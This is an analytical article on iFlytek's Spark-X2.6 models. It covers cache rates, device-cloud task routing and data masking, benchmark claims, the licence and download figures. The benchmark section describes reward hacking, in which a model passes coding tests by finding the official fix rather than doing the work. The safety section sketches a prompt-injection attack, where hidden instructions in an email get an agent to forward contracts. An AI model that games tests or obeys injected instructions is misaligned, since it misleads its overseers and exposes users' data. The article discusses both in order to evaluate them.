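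iFlytek's new figure is normal for a coding agent, given the 98.7% for DeepSeek's coding tasks, but would be remarkable for a chat service. Suppose a service handled only research agents, with a rate of 20%, and coding agents, with a rate of 98.7%. If coding grew from 55% to 96% of its input, its overall rate would rise from 63% to 95.7% without any improvement to the cache. Nothing suggests that iFlytek's traffic changed that much, but X2.6 is aimed at coding and agents, and a test made up of such tasks would produce a higher rate than an earlier model's traffic.

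iFlytek also hasn't said whether it counts tokens or requests. It charges less for cached input tokens, so it must count them for billing, and the published rate probably does the same. If it counted requests, a request that reused one short instruction could be a hit even when the chips had to process everything else.

The starting point of 63% is just as unclear. 光锥智能 calls this only the rate before optimisation, which could mean the rate for the X2.5 service or for an early version of X2.6 with its longer context window. In the second case, the baseline would be a system iFlytek never offered to customers.

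The 4.5-fold figure also comes without a comparison with Nvidia hardware. In the code repair, eight 910Bs with the better cache finish in 99 seconds, while eight H200s with the worse one take 117. Good storage can therefore make up for a weaker chip when the competitor's system is badly run. But a competitor can add the same layers of storage, and the H200s would then finish in 35 seconds. Most of the remaining difference is in decoding, which takes the 910B three times as long because of its lower memory bandwidth, however much earlier work the system has stored.

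## Dividing tasks between the device and the cloud

A task that runs entirely on the user's machine puts no load on iFlytek's servers, so the speed of the servers' chips doesn't matter for it. 赵 reports that Liu thinks people habitually send everything to the cloud, even though many of their requests don't need it. Phones, PCs, glasses, car systems and robots could do part of the work, which would save tokens and keep personal information off public networks. iFlytek therefore presented X2.6 with a system for deciding where each task runs.

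### Three routes for a task

The device model determines whether a task runs on the device, in the cloud or on both. 澎湃新闻 lists three criteria: how hard the task is, whether the device model can do it, and how much protection the data needs. 界面 writes that the device model does this routing once, which presumably means at the start.

A router in the cloud would have to receive a request before it could classify it as too confidential to send. Running the router on the device avoids this problem, but a model with 4 billion parameters then has to identify which tasks are too difficult for it.

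The two models can share a task in two ways, one of which iFlytek calls 云指导端 ("the cloud guides the device"). The cloud model supplies a general method and the device model applies it to the user's files, so a company can use the cloud model's planning ability without handing over its documents, as 摩羯商业评论's *大模型进入“省Token”时代，科大讯飞把AI拉回任务本身* (2026) explains. For example, an accountant looking for duplicate payments might get back instructions to group the invoices by supplier, compare amounts and dates, then check near matches against delivery notes. The device model would carry out those steps on the company's ledger without uploading it, although the question sent to the cloud would still reveal what the accountant was looking for.

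In 端云分工 ("division of labour between device and cloud"), a model on the device and a model in the cloud each do part of the work. *端云协同，打通AI落地关键堵点* (都芃, 2026) describes how this could help a research team with a technical problem. The device model reads the team's experiment records, failure logs and drawings, picks out the evidence and puts it in chronological order. The cloud model receives only a search request with the confidential details removed, and searches published papers, standards and patents. The device model then checks the sources one by one and marks where they conflict. This last step is demanding because the device model has to catch the mistakes of a far larger model.

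### The email review and the purchase contract

iFlytek demonstrated both local and shared work at the launch. In the local demonstration, the head of a robot company asked for a review of the week's business. X2.6-4B searched the company's email for the regional weekly reports and their attachments, added up revenue, and compared sales with production and supply. It found that two regional teams were quoting prices to the same customer. The finished report included links to the emails behind its conclusions.

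The second task was to review a purchase contract, and the device model judged that it needed help. The launch reports together give these steps:

1. The device model asks the user for permission to involve the cloud.
2. It finds sensitive details in the contract and masks them.
3. The user checks the masked version, corrects it if necessary and confirms it.
4. The device encrypts the masked text and uploads it. The original file stays on the machine.
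5. The cloud model compares the contract with regulations, searches for outside information and looks for risks that arise from several clauses together.
6. The device puts the original details back and produces a Word file with tracked changes and comments.

吕 says the screen at the masking step showed that the software had marked company names, legal representatives and authorised signatories, dates, account numbers, banks and sums of money, with a count for each category. It had replaced only some of these fields. According to 赵, the risks it later reported included the combined effect of the acceptance and payment terms.

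iFlytek has not explained how the device restores the details, but the usual way is to keep a table of substitutions. A clause might reach the cloud as "Company 1 shall pay Amount 1 into Account 1 within 30 days of acceptance". The cloud model can comment on the 30 days without knowing who Company 1 is. When the reviewed text comes back, the device looks up each placeholder and inserts the original. This works only if the cloud model has left the placeholders intact.

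The email demonstration is stronger evidence for privacy than the contract demonstration. IT之家 reports that the software ran it without an internet connection, so the computer could not upload anything. In the contract demonstration, privacy depended on how well the device model and the user did the masking. iFlytek chose both demonstrations for the stage, so they don't show how often such tasks fail.

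### What masking can miss

IT之家 writes that the company's most important sensitive fields never left the device, but that can only be true of the fields the software replaced. 吕 more carefully says that how accurately the software detects sensitive fields, how completely it masks them and which data it sends all depend on the particular installation.

Even a good detector will often miss something in a long document. Suppose a contract contains 40 sensitive details and the device model finds each with a probability of 99%. The chance that it finds all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one contract in three would still contain at least one of them. The user is meant to catch these missed details when checking the document, but people tend to read less closely after approving a hundred correctly masked contracts.

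Encryption protects the text on its way to the server, but the cloud model normally needs to process it in readable form, so encryption does not help if a detail is sent by mistake.

Some information is also hard to mask because it comes from a combination of details rather than a single field. A contract for an unusual component, with a delivery schedule and a clause about a particular port, may identify the buyer to anyone who knows the industry. Language models are good at such inferences. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had GPT-4 guess personal attributes such as location, age and income from people's Reddit posts, and its first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. Common anonymisation tools gave only limited protection, because clues remained in the rest of the text.

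Masking more would make the review worse. If the device replaces every sum, the cloud model can't check whether the instalments add up to the total price or whether a penalty exceeds a legal limit. If the device replaces every date, the cloud model can't tell whether a payment falls due before the buyer has had time to inspect the goods. This may be why the software left some of the marked fields unmasked. 界面 reports that users can set their own masking rules, so each company can make the trade-off itself but is also responsible for getting the rules right.

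### How iFlytek trains the router

iFlytek trains the router with what it calls a 评语模型, literally a "comment model", which acts as a critic. As 都芃 describes the method, the device model and the cloud model each attempt the same task several times. The critic compares the quality of the two groups of answers, and the system turns the comparison into a reward for the router. Liu Quan, who leads the subsidiary behind the device models, likens the router to a dispatcher who hands out jobs and the critic to a referee.

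Suppose the critic gives the device model's attempts an average of 0.78 out of 1 and the cloud model's 0.80. The difference is too small to justify using the cloud, so the router should earn a reward for keeping the task local. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.80, it should earn a reward for sending the task to the cloud. The reward must therefore include some penalty for using the cloud, or the router would learn to send almost everything to the stronger model. iFlytek has not said how large this penalty is.

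都芃 and 界面 both mention "alternating" training without saying what alternates. Most likely, the router is held fixed while the models are trained, and then the models are held fixed while the router is trained. The right route for a task depends on what the device model can do, so each improvement in that model makes some of what the router learned earlier outdated.

The router needs something other than a comparison of answer quality to determine which data is confidential, such as fixed rules, the user's settings or a separate set of labelled examples. The cloud model might well review an unmasked contract better than a masked one, and a critic given only the results would then rate the unmasked version higher.

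Researchers have studied how to choose between a weak and a strong model for several years. *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, uses a cascade: a cheap model answers first, a small scoring model estimates whether the answer is reliable, and the system calls a more expensive model only if it isn't. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, uses a router trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers to choose a model before either has answered. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the router kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85% on a conversation test, but only about 35% on a school mathematics test.

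iFlytek's router decides in advance, like *RouteLLM*. A cascade would seem to suit a device better, because a local attempt costs no cloud tokens and the system has an actual answer to judge. The drawback is delay, since an agent might work for several minutes before anything showed that it had failed. 摩羯商业评论 names timely escalation, to the cloud or to a person, as one of the tests of any such system. The launch reports don't say whether X2.6 can move a task to the cloud after the device model has started on it.

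Published research also supports the idea that the two models can share a task. In *Minions* (2025), Narayan, Biderman and colleagues had a cloud model write instructions for small jobs, which a local model then carried out on sections of a long document. With an 8-billion-parameter local model, this kept 97.9% of the cloud model's performance and cut cloud costs by a factor of 5.7. Liu's claim, reported by IT之家, that cooperation reduces token costs more than fivefold is therefore plausible for reading long documents. Savings that large would be harder to achieve on tasks that mostly require reasoning.

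### What 96.1% accuracy leaves open

iFlytek says that the router's accuracy has risen from 81.2% to 96.1%. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would now choose the wrong route for 39, compared with 188 before. The consequences of these 39 errors vary a great deal:

| Right route | Router's choice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Local, because the task is easy | Cloud | Extra cost and delay |
| Local, because the data is confidential | Cloud or shared | Possible exposure of data |
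| Cloud or shared, because the task is hard | Local | A poor answer, and work to redo |

A user can often notice a poor answer and rerun the task, but cannot take back a confidential document once it has reached someone else's server.

In the contract procedure, masking and the user's check come after routing, so a routing error alone does not expose the data. Suppose half of the 39 errors per 1,000 tasks send something to the cloud that should have stayed on the device, and a fifth of those involve confidential data. That makes about four tasks in 1,000. If masking and checking prevent exposure in 95% of these cases, about one task in 5,000 still leaks confidential data. A hospital that ran 5,000 tasks a day would have about one leak a day. These shares are assumptions, as iFlytek has published no breakdown of the errors.

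A single accuracy figure also may not show whether iFlytek traded accuracy for privacy. The company could make the router keep a task on the device whenever the data might be sensitive. This would reduce leaks but lower accuracy, since more hard tasks would stay with the weaker model. A version with 94% accuracy could therefore be safer for a law firm than one with 96.1%.

It is also unclear how iFlytek decides which route was right. If the critic that trained the router also graded the test, the 96.1% figure would measure how often the router agrees with the critic. The comparison with 81.2% is valid only if both tests used the same tasks and the same two models. If the device model had become much stronger or weaker between tests, the correct route would have changed for many tasks.

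### What the device model can complete

The arrangement saves little if the device model can't do much alone. iFlytek says its device model, X2.6-4B, covers 41.9% of agent tasks and that it aims for over 60% next. 赵 links the result to a new post-training method that tracks what the small model can do and adjusts the teacher models and training material accordingly. According to 摩羯商业评论, the teachers come from a pool of coding and agent models in the cloud.

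The reports disagree about the 12.8% that iFlytek gives for comparison. 每日经济新闻 attributes it to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and calls it the best previous result for a 4-billion-parameter model. 界面 and 都芃 give it as the industry norm. 吕's wording suggests that it was iFlytek's own earlier figure. The attribution to Qwen is the most specific and probably correct, and iFlytek may have used that model to represent the industry. If the figure is Qwen's, it is little evidence of how much Spark has improved since X2.5.

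"Coverage" (覆盖度) is not a standard measure, and iFlytek has published neither the tasks nor the pass mark. It may be the share of individual tasks that the model completes, or the share of task types that it handles well enough. The second measure can exaggerate progress. Suppose there are 100 task types, and a type counts as covered when the model succeeds at least 80% of the time. A model that improved from 75% to 82% on 30 types would gain 30 points of coverage while completing only about two more tasks in every hundred.

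Liu's forecast that 60% of work will be done locally, 30% jointly and 10% in the cloud covers applications of every kind, including simple ones such as summarising a page, while the 41.9% covers only agent tasks. If the device model can do 95% of the simple tasks (an assumed figure) and 41.9% of the agent tasks, it can do at least 60% of all tasks as long as no more than about two-thirds are agent tasks. If all the work were agent tasks, the device model would fall 18 percentage points short of 60%. An office that mostly drafts and summarises could therefore do 60% of its work locally, but a software company that wants agents to write its code could not yet.

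The forecast also counts tasks rather than the computing they need. The table gives an example with 100 tasks, assuming joint work uses a fifth of the cloud tokens, in line with Liu's claim.

| 100 tasks | All in the cloud | Divided 60/30/10 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task takes 100,000 tokens | 10 million | 1.6 million | 84% |
| Local tasks take 5,000 tokens, joint ones 50,000 and cloud ones 1 million | 11.8 million | 10.3 million | 13% |

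The second case is closer to how agents behave, because the hardest tasks are usually the longest. iFlytek reports a figure between the two, saying the device-cloud arrangement saves about 44% of tokens on WinWork, its platform of digital employees. Long tasks will therefore remain the main load on the servers described in the previous section, even if most requests never reach them.

### Why iFlytek turned to small models

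Liu argues that unequal access to computing power matters least for small models. According to 每日经济新闻, his reasoning is that Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's but are good enough to train a model that runs on a device, so iFlytek can compete there on nearly equal terms. Liu also said the company would not make its cloud models very large.

The arithmetic supports this for training. Pretraining the 4B model would take about five days on the cluster assumed in the earlier estimates, compared with 35 for the cloud model. iFlytek also needs no accelerators to serve the smaller model, since customers run it on their own machines.

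iFlytek also has commercial reasons to run some tasks on the device. 摩羯商业评论 points out that much of the company's income comes from equipment, licences and yearly service contracts, where the customer pays a fixed price and every call to the cloud reduces the profit. iFlytek also sells devices that could hold a small model, and its M50 grading machine already scans papers and marks objective questions without the cloud. Liu also appealed to companies' fear that an AI provider will learn from the data they send it, a fear that applies just as much to iFlytek's own cloud. Liu cited complaints by Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir.

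But small models only partly offset the disadvantage of having fewer chips. Liu acknowledges that a company without a capable cloud model can't train a good device model either. A rival with more chips can build stronger teacher models, generate more practice attempts and test more training methods, and use the results to train a device model of the same size.

Rivals Google and Xiaomi also released small models in the week of the launch, according to IT之家. Apple has two models for the device and three for the cloud, and the phone maker Honor is working with Alibaba's Qwen team on a similar split between device and cloud. In August, 快科技's *本地跑AI不输云端 vivo蓝心拿下手机端侧大模型第一名* (2026) reported that a 3-billion-parameter model from the phone maker vivo had come first in SuperCLUE's ranking of on-device models. Phone makers control the operating system, battery and default assistant on their devices,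 which iFlytek can do only on its own hardware.

iFlytek's choice of a 4-billion-parameter model may not remain an advantage for long. Liu told 都芃's newspaper that this size is both the minimum for agent tasks and the maximum for mainstream consumer hardware. A month after the launch, *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步* (雁秋, 2026) described how the Chinese company ModelBest runs a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on an iPhone 18 Pro Max. The phone keeps the weights, about 15 GB at 4 bits, in its flash storage. While one layer is calculating, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need and loads them in advance. The model produces more than 20 tokens per second and uses about 3 GB of working memory. The 4B Spark model needs almost as much memory for its weights alone. Liu's limit may still hold for ordinary phones, since the iPhone 18 Pro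 Max is a top-end device.

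## Benchmark results and what they show

The most specific evidence of the Spark-X2.6 cloud model's performance comes from IT之家's launch report, which says that it ranked first on two coding tests, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Bench Multilingual. The report gives neither the scores nor the models it beat. Global Times and 界面 write only that it matched leading systems on several unnamed public tests. iFlytek does not appear to have published the scores, so the best one can do is work out what scores it would have needed to come first.

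### What the coding tests measure

In both benchmarks, the model gets a real code repository as it stood before a developer fixed a bug or added a feature, and a written description of the problem. It works as an agent to edit the files. Automated tests then check the changes. Some of these tests failed before the changes and must now pass, and the rest passed before and must still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks that meet both conditions.

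The best-known test of this kind, SWE-Bench Verified, has 500 tasks, all in Python. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is harder and has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-Bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, including Java, Rust and PHP.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness. The harness determines which search and editing tools the model has, how much of a long error message it receives and how many steps it may take. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists February 2026 results for three models under two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.5% with the first and 43% with the second, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% and 42.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.6% and 50.2%. Sonnet beat Kimi under both harnesses, but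 Kimi's developer could have shown a four-point lead over Sonnet by comparing Kimi's score under the first harness with Sonnet's under the second.

Giving every model the same instructions avoids this. But it also leaves out the quality of each developer's harness, which paying customers care about, as the programmer Simon Willison points out about SWE-Bench's own leaderboard.

Scores also depend on how the tester counts repeated attempts. In *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results*, the developer suyoumo ran several models on 151 of the tasks, apparently three times each. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 48 tasks (32%) at least once and 28 (19%) every time, and 25.8% of all its attempts succeeded. Any of these percentages could be reported as its headline score.

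### What first place would have required

LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, which tracks published scores, ranks Anthropic's models highest, with 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, 89.9% for Opus 5.5 and 81.3% for Sonnet 5.5. These scores are comparable with one another because Anthropic ran all three models at maximum effort and averaged five trials. The Fable 5.2 score dates from November, after the Spark launch. The highest score dated before 22 October is 80.3%, for Claude Fable 5 in June.

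If X2.6 had beaten that, the launch reports would surely have mentioned it, and Global Times would probably have made a stronger claim than "comparable to leading industry systems". iFlytek more likely ranked X2.6 within a chosen group, such as Chinese models, open models or models of a similar size. One hint is that IT之家 compares its price with that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the same paragraph. The earlier DeepSeek-V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, nearly as many as X2.6, and scored 73.3% on the multilingual test in Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual (pass@1)*. That was the highest score among the five models listed there in May, ahead of Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 at 69.3%.

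Another tracker, AI Stats, lists scores of 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73% for Kimi K2.5 on the same test. Scores on such trackers may be unreliable, since AI Stats also lists a coding score for a Xiaomi text-to-speech model.

The news digest traeai reports that LongCat-2.0, a larger model that Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips, scored 59.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. iFlytek's comparison could have included DeepSeek V4.1 but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose launch 每日经济新闻 reported only on 25 October. Nobody can fairly rank X2.6 against any of these three models until iFlytek publishes a score and the settings it used.

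Other developers tested their models under quite different settings, according to the notes on LLM Reference. Alibaba corrected faulty tasks before testing Qwen3.8-Flash, which scored 62.5% with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. Nex-AGI used its own harness for Nex-N2.5-Max, which scored 65.7%. Ornith marks a solution wrong if the model passed the tests without doing the work (reward hacking), for example by finding the official fix in the repository's history.

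A narrow first place would mean little. For a model that solves about 60% of 731 tasks, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 3.6 percentage points either way. For a model that solves 73% of 300 tasks, the margin is about 5 points. If Spark led the multilingual test by one or two points, a different selection of 300 tasks could easily have put another model first.

### The device model against its rivals

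According to 每日经济新闻, the small model, X2.6-4B, beats the similarly sized Qwen3.5-4B from Alibaba and Gemma4-E4B from Google on eight measures. It also beats Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than twice as many parameters, on seven of the eight and falls slightly short on understanding long texts. IT之家 says only that it outperforms "some" 9-billion-parameter models. The launch reports don't give the scores or identify the other seven measures.

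Its predecessor is better documented. SparkLLM's model card for X2.5-4B reports 21 tests. The table shows eight of them, and the coding tests come later. An asterisk marks a score the team took from another developer's model card or paper.

| Test | What it measures | Spark-X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | Correct use of tools | 65.1 | 50.3* | 36.9 | 66.1* |
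| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 75.1 | 79.9* | 42.2* | 79.1* |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 90.7 | 83.0 | 42.5* | 88.2 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 75.0 | 59.2 | 44.0* | 64.5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 56.3 | 57.0* | 34.7 | 63.0* |
| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 12.3 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
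| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 67.4 | 67.2 | 54.5 | 77.2 |

Across the card, X2.5-4B beat Qwen3.5-4B on 19 of 21 tests, Qwen3.5-9B on 14 of 21, and Gemma4-E4B on all 18 for which the card has both scores. With a selective choice of eight tests, X2.5-4B would already have beaten Qwen3.5-9B on seven, so the October claim does not by itself show that X2.6-4B is better than its predecessor. The most informative part of the claim concerns long texts, because X2.5-4B was 0.7 points behind Qwen3.5-4B on AA-LCR. If iFlytek used the same test again, X2.6-4B has improved at least a little.

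X2.5-4B's record against Qwen3.5-9B also varies with the source of Qwen's scores. On the eight tests where SparkLLM used a published score for Qwen, X2.5-4B won four and lost four. On the 13 where SparkLLM seems to have tested Qwen itself, X2.5-4B won ten. SparkLLM may have had an innocent reason to run its own tests, since many of the 13 are newer and may have had no published Qwen score. Qwen could also have done worse because the team had built the test setup around its own model.

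The BrowseComp scores give some reason to suspect the test setup. Qwen3.5-4B scored 14.3 and the larger Qwen3.5-9B only 8.3, although the 9B model does better on most of the other tests. If the harness handled Qwen's tool calls badly or stopped its searches early, Spark's lead of more than 26 points would partly result from the setup. The model card gives the sampling settings for Spark but does not describe the search tools or step limits.

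### A higher score on the harder test

Oddly, X2.5-4B scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro (44.4) than on SWE-Bench Verified (41.6), which is usually easier. The other models with scores on all three coding tests, including four shown in the table, did best on Verified.

| Model | Pro | Verified | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-X2.5-4B | 44.4 | 41.6 | 53.3 |
| Spark-X2.5-1.7B | 10.4 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
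| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.8* | 53.1* | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.4* | 38.8* | 27.7 |
| Gemma4-12B | 21.9* | 44.2* | 32.5* |

Chance is not a good explanation for the reversal. The difference between the two Spark scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so chance could produce a 2.8-point reversal in a single model. But Qwen3.5-4B, which has the smallest gap of the other four models, scored 9.4 points higher on Verified. Spark's gap differs from Qwen's by about 12 points, more than four standard errors.

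SparkLLM may have used different settings for the two tests. A better harness, more steps or a longer context on Pro could raise its score above that of the easier test. Anyone can download the model, so running both tests with the same harness would be a fairly inexpensive way to settle this.

The training data could also have favoured languages other than Python. X2.5-4B did best on Multilingual and worst on Verified, the only one of the three made up entirely of Python tasks. If this is the reason, the model's score on Pro should be noticeably lower for Python tasks than for Go or TypeScript tasks. The 1.7B model is some evidence against this explanation, because it went through the training described on the same card and shows the usual pattern, though it may have been too small to benefit.

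A less flattering possibility is that the training data contained problems close to those in Pro and Multilingual. Both benchmarks take their tasks from public repositories, so this could have happened unintentionally. Contamination may also have inflated the rivals' scores on Verified, which is older and whose solutions have circulated for longer. Scale AI keeps some Pro tasks private, and a large drop in Spark-X2.6's score on those would point to contamination.

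X2.5-4B might also have found a way to pass Pro's tests without making a proper repair, which its transcripts could show. Or a number in the table may be a typo. The card doesn't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

Pro and Multilingual are the two tests on which iFlytek says the X2.6 cloud model came first. If the harness or the training data raised the small model's scores on them, the same could be true of the large model, which iFlytek released a few weeks later. A score for X2.6 on Verified would therefore be especially useful, but the launch reports don't mention one.

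The high score is another reason to rerun the benchmark. In February, Wizwand listed DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, at 46% on SWE-Bench Pro. It would be an extraordinary improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model to score 44.4% half a year later. That is not impossible, since small models have improved quickly, but the harnesses may well have differed.

### Tests by outsiders

Two well-known rankings from the summer were published too early to include X2.5 or X2.6. Arena, formerly LMArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In the early August ranking, reported by IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points. Among Chinese models, the report singled out Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in sixth place, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in fourteenth with 1485, and an older Qwen. A gap of 22 points means voters would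 prefer Fable to Kimi about 53% of the time, so Arena ratings are weak evidence of which of two leading models would be better at a long coding task.

SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, tested 12 Chinese models in July. Agentic coding counts for a quarter of its overall score. Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48, ahead of Kimi K3 with 70.68. 快科技 named seven models in its report on the results, none of them from iFlytek.

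Third-party results for the X2.6 cloud model are hard to find. It is not in LLM Reference's top 25 for SWE-Bench Pro, where the lowest score is 60.3%, but that may only mean it had no published score.

Outsiders have tried the small model more often, but mostly to see whether it runs, as in the memory, speed and hidden-password tests described earlier. MindStudio's hands-on test, *Spark X2.5 4B*, included coding tasks and found gaps in the model's handling of languages, although the card claims support for more than 200. None of these testers tried to repeat the 21 tests on the card.

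### Liu's claim about real deployments

According to Global Times, Liu said the model's performance in state-owned enterprises, education, healthcare and judicial services "outperforms its public benchmark scores". Taken literally, this is hard to evaluate, because the percentage of code faults repaired and the usefulness of a lesson plan can't be measured on the same scale. Liu presumably meant that Spark compares better with its rivals in those settings than on public tests.

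That could well be true, since iFlytek knows these customers well and a public coding test doesn't measure that knowledge. A school may be better off with a weaker model that covers the local curriculum and connects to its homework system than with a stronger one that doesn't.

iFlytek's figures, however, are for whole products. 澎湃新闻 reports that more than 14,000 teachers gave its teaching assistant an average satisfaction rating of 4.7, compared with 4.0 for the best in the industry, and that its legal assistant makes handling a case at least 45% more efficient. AI云科技汇's *星火X2.6、Agent OS、星辰TaaS首发亮相，科大讯飞加速AI走向产业生产力* (2026) adds that a system for reviewing bids at the state-owned energy group 国家能源集团 is 97% accurate. iFlytek announced X2.6 only that week, so most of this use probably involved earlier models. The article does not say which model the bid-review system uses.

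If 95 out of 100 bids meet a requirement, a program that approves every bid is 95% accurate, so the important figure is how many of the other five the system catches. A teacher's rating covers the interface and the ready-made teaching materials as well as the model, and it isn't clear whether the same teachers also rated the rival products. 快科技 earlier reported that the 1.7B version of X2.5 carried out 90.3% of commands correctly on a smart-home test, in 0.85 seconds on average. That is impressive for its size, but a household that gave it 20 commands a day would see about two failures daily.

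Tests built around real jobs have generally shown the opposite of what Liu describes. Five days after the launch, Alter wrote in 钛媒体 that scores on old leaderboards are close to the maximum, while the leading models fail new workplace tests. On one tracking site, 105 of the 295 benchmarks scored out of 100 had a top score above 90, but the best model on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, scored 38.3%. The *DAYJOB* ranking covers 20 models, including five from Chinese developers but none from iFlytek.

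Liu's claim could be tested in a similar way. A law firm could have X2.6 and several rivals review contracts that no developer has seen, using the same harness and reference material. Lawyers would then mark the reviews without knowing which model wrote them, recording missed risks, false alarms and correction time. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one would take about 1,100 contracts per model if each model reviewed different contracts, and probably fewer if they all reviewed the same ones.

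iFlytek could test how much of the benefit comes from Spark itself by replacing it with a rival model in its legal assistant and leaving everything else unchanged. If lawyers did equally well with the rival model, the advantage would come from iFlytek's product and data, and it would not be evidence that X2.6 is a better model than its benchmark scores suggest.

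## Downloadable weights, licence, price and revenue

Outsiders can test both Spark-X2.6 models, but they can run only the small one, X2.6-4B, on their own machines. The cloud model runs on iFlytek's servers, where the company can change it at any time. The Global Times called Spark-X2.6 open source, but its reporter probably applied the small model's status to the whole family. 吕 reports that iFlytek opened X2.6-4B at the launch, and IT之家 calls only that model open source.

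### What can be downloaded

XHToken put six X2.6-4B entries on Hugging Face in October. One is the finished model and another is the base model, before post-training. Three contain compressed weights, stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers, 8-bit integers or 4-bit integers. The last is in GGUF, a file format for programs such as llama.cpp that run models on ordinary PCs.

| Model | Weights on Hugging Face or GitCode | Licence | iFlytek's hosted service |
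|---|---|---|---|
| X2.6 cloud model | None found | No public licence found | Paid |
| X2.6-4B | Yes, since the launch | Apache 2.0 | Free for a limited time |
| X2.6-1.7B | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| X2.6-4B-DSpark | Yes, since 4 December | Apache 2.0 | Not a standalone model |

Local Model Watch's *「Spark-X2.6-4B-DSpark」テキスト生成モデル* (2026) describes the newest item, DSpark, an add-on with 624 million parameters. It makes the 4B model faster by letting it produce several tokens each time it reads its weights from memory. DSpark drafts up to seven tokens at once. The 4B model checks them together, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one of its own.

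In the developers' tests, each check produced between 4.0 and 4.6 tokens on average. DSpark made output 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and an Apple M5 Pro, and the slowest setup went from 31 to 77 tokens per second. It helped most with mathematics and least with open-ended conversation, where the next words are harder to predict. The answers should be as good as before, since every token must still pass the 4B model's check. Setting it up may take some work, because Local Model Watch did not find DSpark among the model types registered in llama.cpp, vLLM or Apple's MLX.

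The models SparkLLM described on GitCode in late November were also all small. On Hugging Face, the team calls the Spark family "proprietary", and LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B* (2026) lists the previous cloud model's weights as "Not released". iFlytek could still publish the X2.6 weights but does not appear to have promised to.

China Telecom has published the weights of its similarly sized model, trained on Huawei chips, so neither the size nor the hardware prevents a release. Few people could run the Spark cloud model at home, since its weights take up 293 GB even at 8 bits, but hospitals, universities and rival cloud companies could run it. That may be part of iFlytek's reason for not releasing the weights, because the company sells installations on customers' premises. According to IT之家, the products at the launch included an office machine for running large models locally.

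### What the licence allows

The small model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify or sell it without paying iFlytek or publishing their changes. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers the developers' patents on the published work, but anyone who sues over patents in the work loses that protection. It includes no warranty and no right to use the Spark name as a trademark. iFlytek can stop publishing new versions, but it can't withdraw the licence for existing ones from people who comply with it.

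A hospital could therefore run X2.6-4B without an internet connection and train it further on its own records. SparkLLM recommends LLaMA-Factory, a free program, for this training. The base version suits developers who want to do their own post-training. Comparing its weights with those of the X2.5 base model could also help to settle how iFlytek made X2.6-4B. If the weights are identical, the team changed only the later stages of training.

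To reproduce the model, outsiders would also need the training text, the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the software that ran the training. In early September, XHToken's 18 GitCode repositories held small models and tools for running and fine-tuning them, many of them copies of other developers' software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, expects an open-source AI system to come with its training code and detailed information about its data. By that standard, X2.6-4B is more accurately described as "open weights" than as open source.

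The "fully domestic" claim does not limit the small models to Chinese hardware. 快科技 reported that the X2.5 versions work on Nvidia hardware and on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei, Hygon and Houmo. SparkLLM recommends one download site for users of Huawei's chips and another for users of Hygon's. Because the architecture has not changed, running X2.6-4B on the same hardware should take little extra work.

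### How many people use the small models

According to IT之家, X2.5-4B was among the world's four most downloaded on-device models, with 2.56 million downloads by the October launch. That is about 50,000 a day since its release on 1 September. IT之家 does not explain how iFlytek counted the downloads.

The public download counts are much lower. Before X2.6 came out, the ten X2.5 entries on SparkLLM's Hugging Face page had about 33,000 downloads in total, but Hugging Face shows only the past month's downloads, and that listing probably dates from early September. SparkLLM's GitCode account had a total of about 3,500 by late November. Most of the 2.56 million must have come later or from other sites, such as ModelScope, which SparkLLM recommends to users in China. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because a company that starts a hundred servers may download the same file a hundred times.

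### Safety documentation

The documentation for the X2.5 small models on GitCode covers benchmarks, installation and fine-tuning, but has no safety evaluation or misuse policy. The 21 published tests all measure ability. Press reports on X2.6 discuss privacy at length but do not mention a safety evaluation.

An evaluation would be particularly useful because iFlytek presents X2.6-4B as an agent. At the launch, the model searched a company's email and opened attachments. An attacker could email that company hidden instructions to forward its latest contracts, a technique known as prompt injection. Running the model locally would not prevent this if the agent can also send email. A buyer would want to know how often the model follows such instructions, and whether the harness asks the user before sending anything.

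Some users have started testing this kind of risk. The day after the X2.5 release, SparkLLM's Hugging Face page listed a new forum post about the safety limits of the 1.7B model's tool use on an Apple computer.

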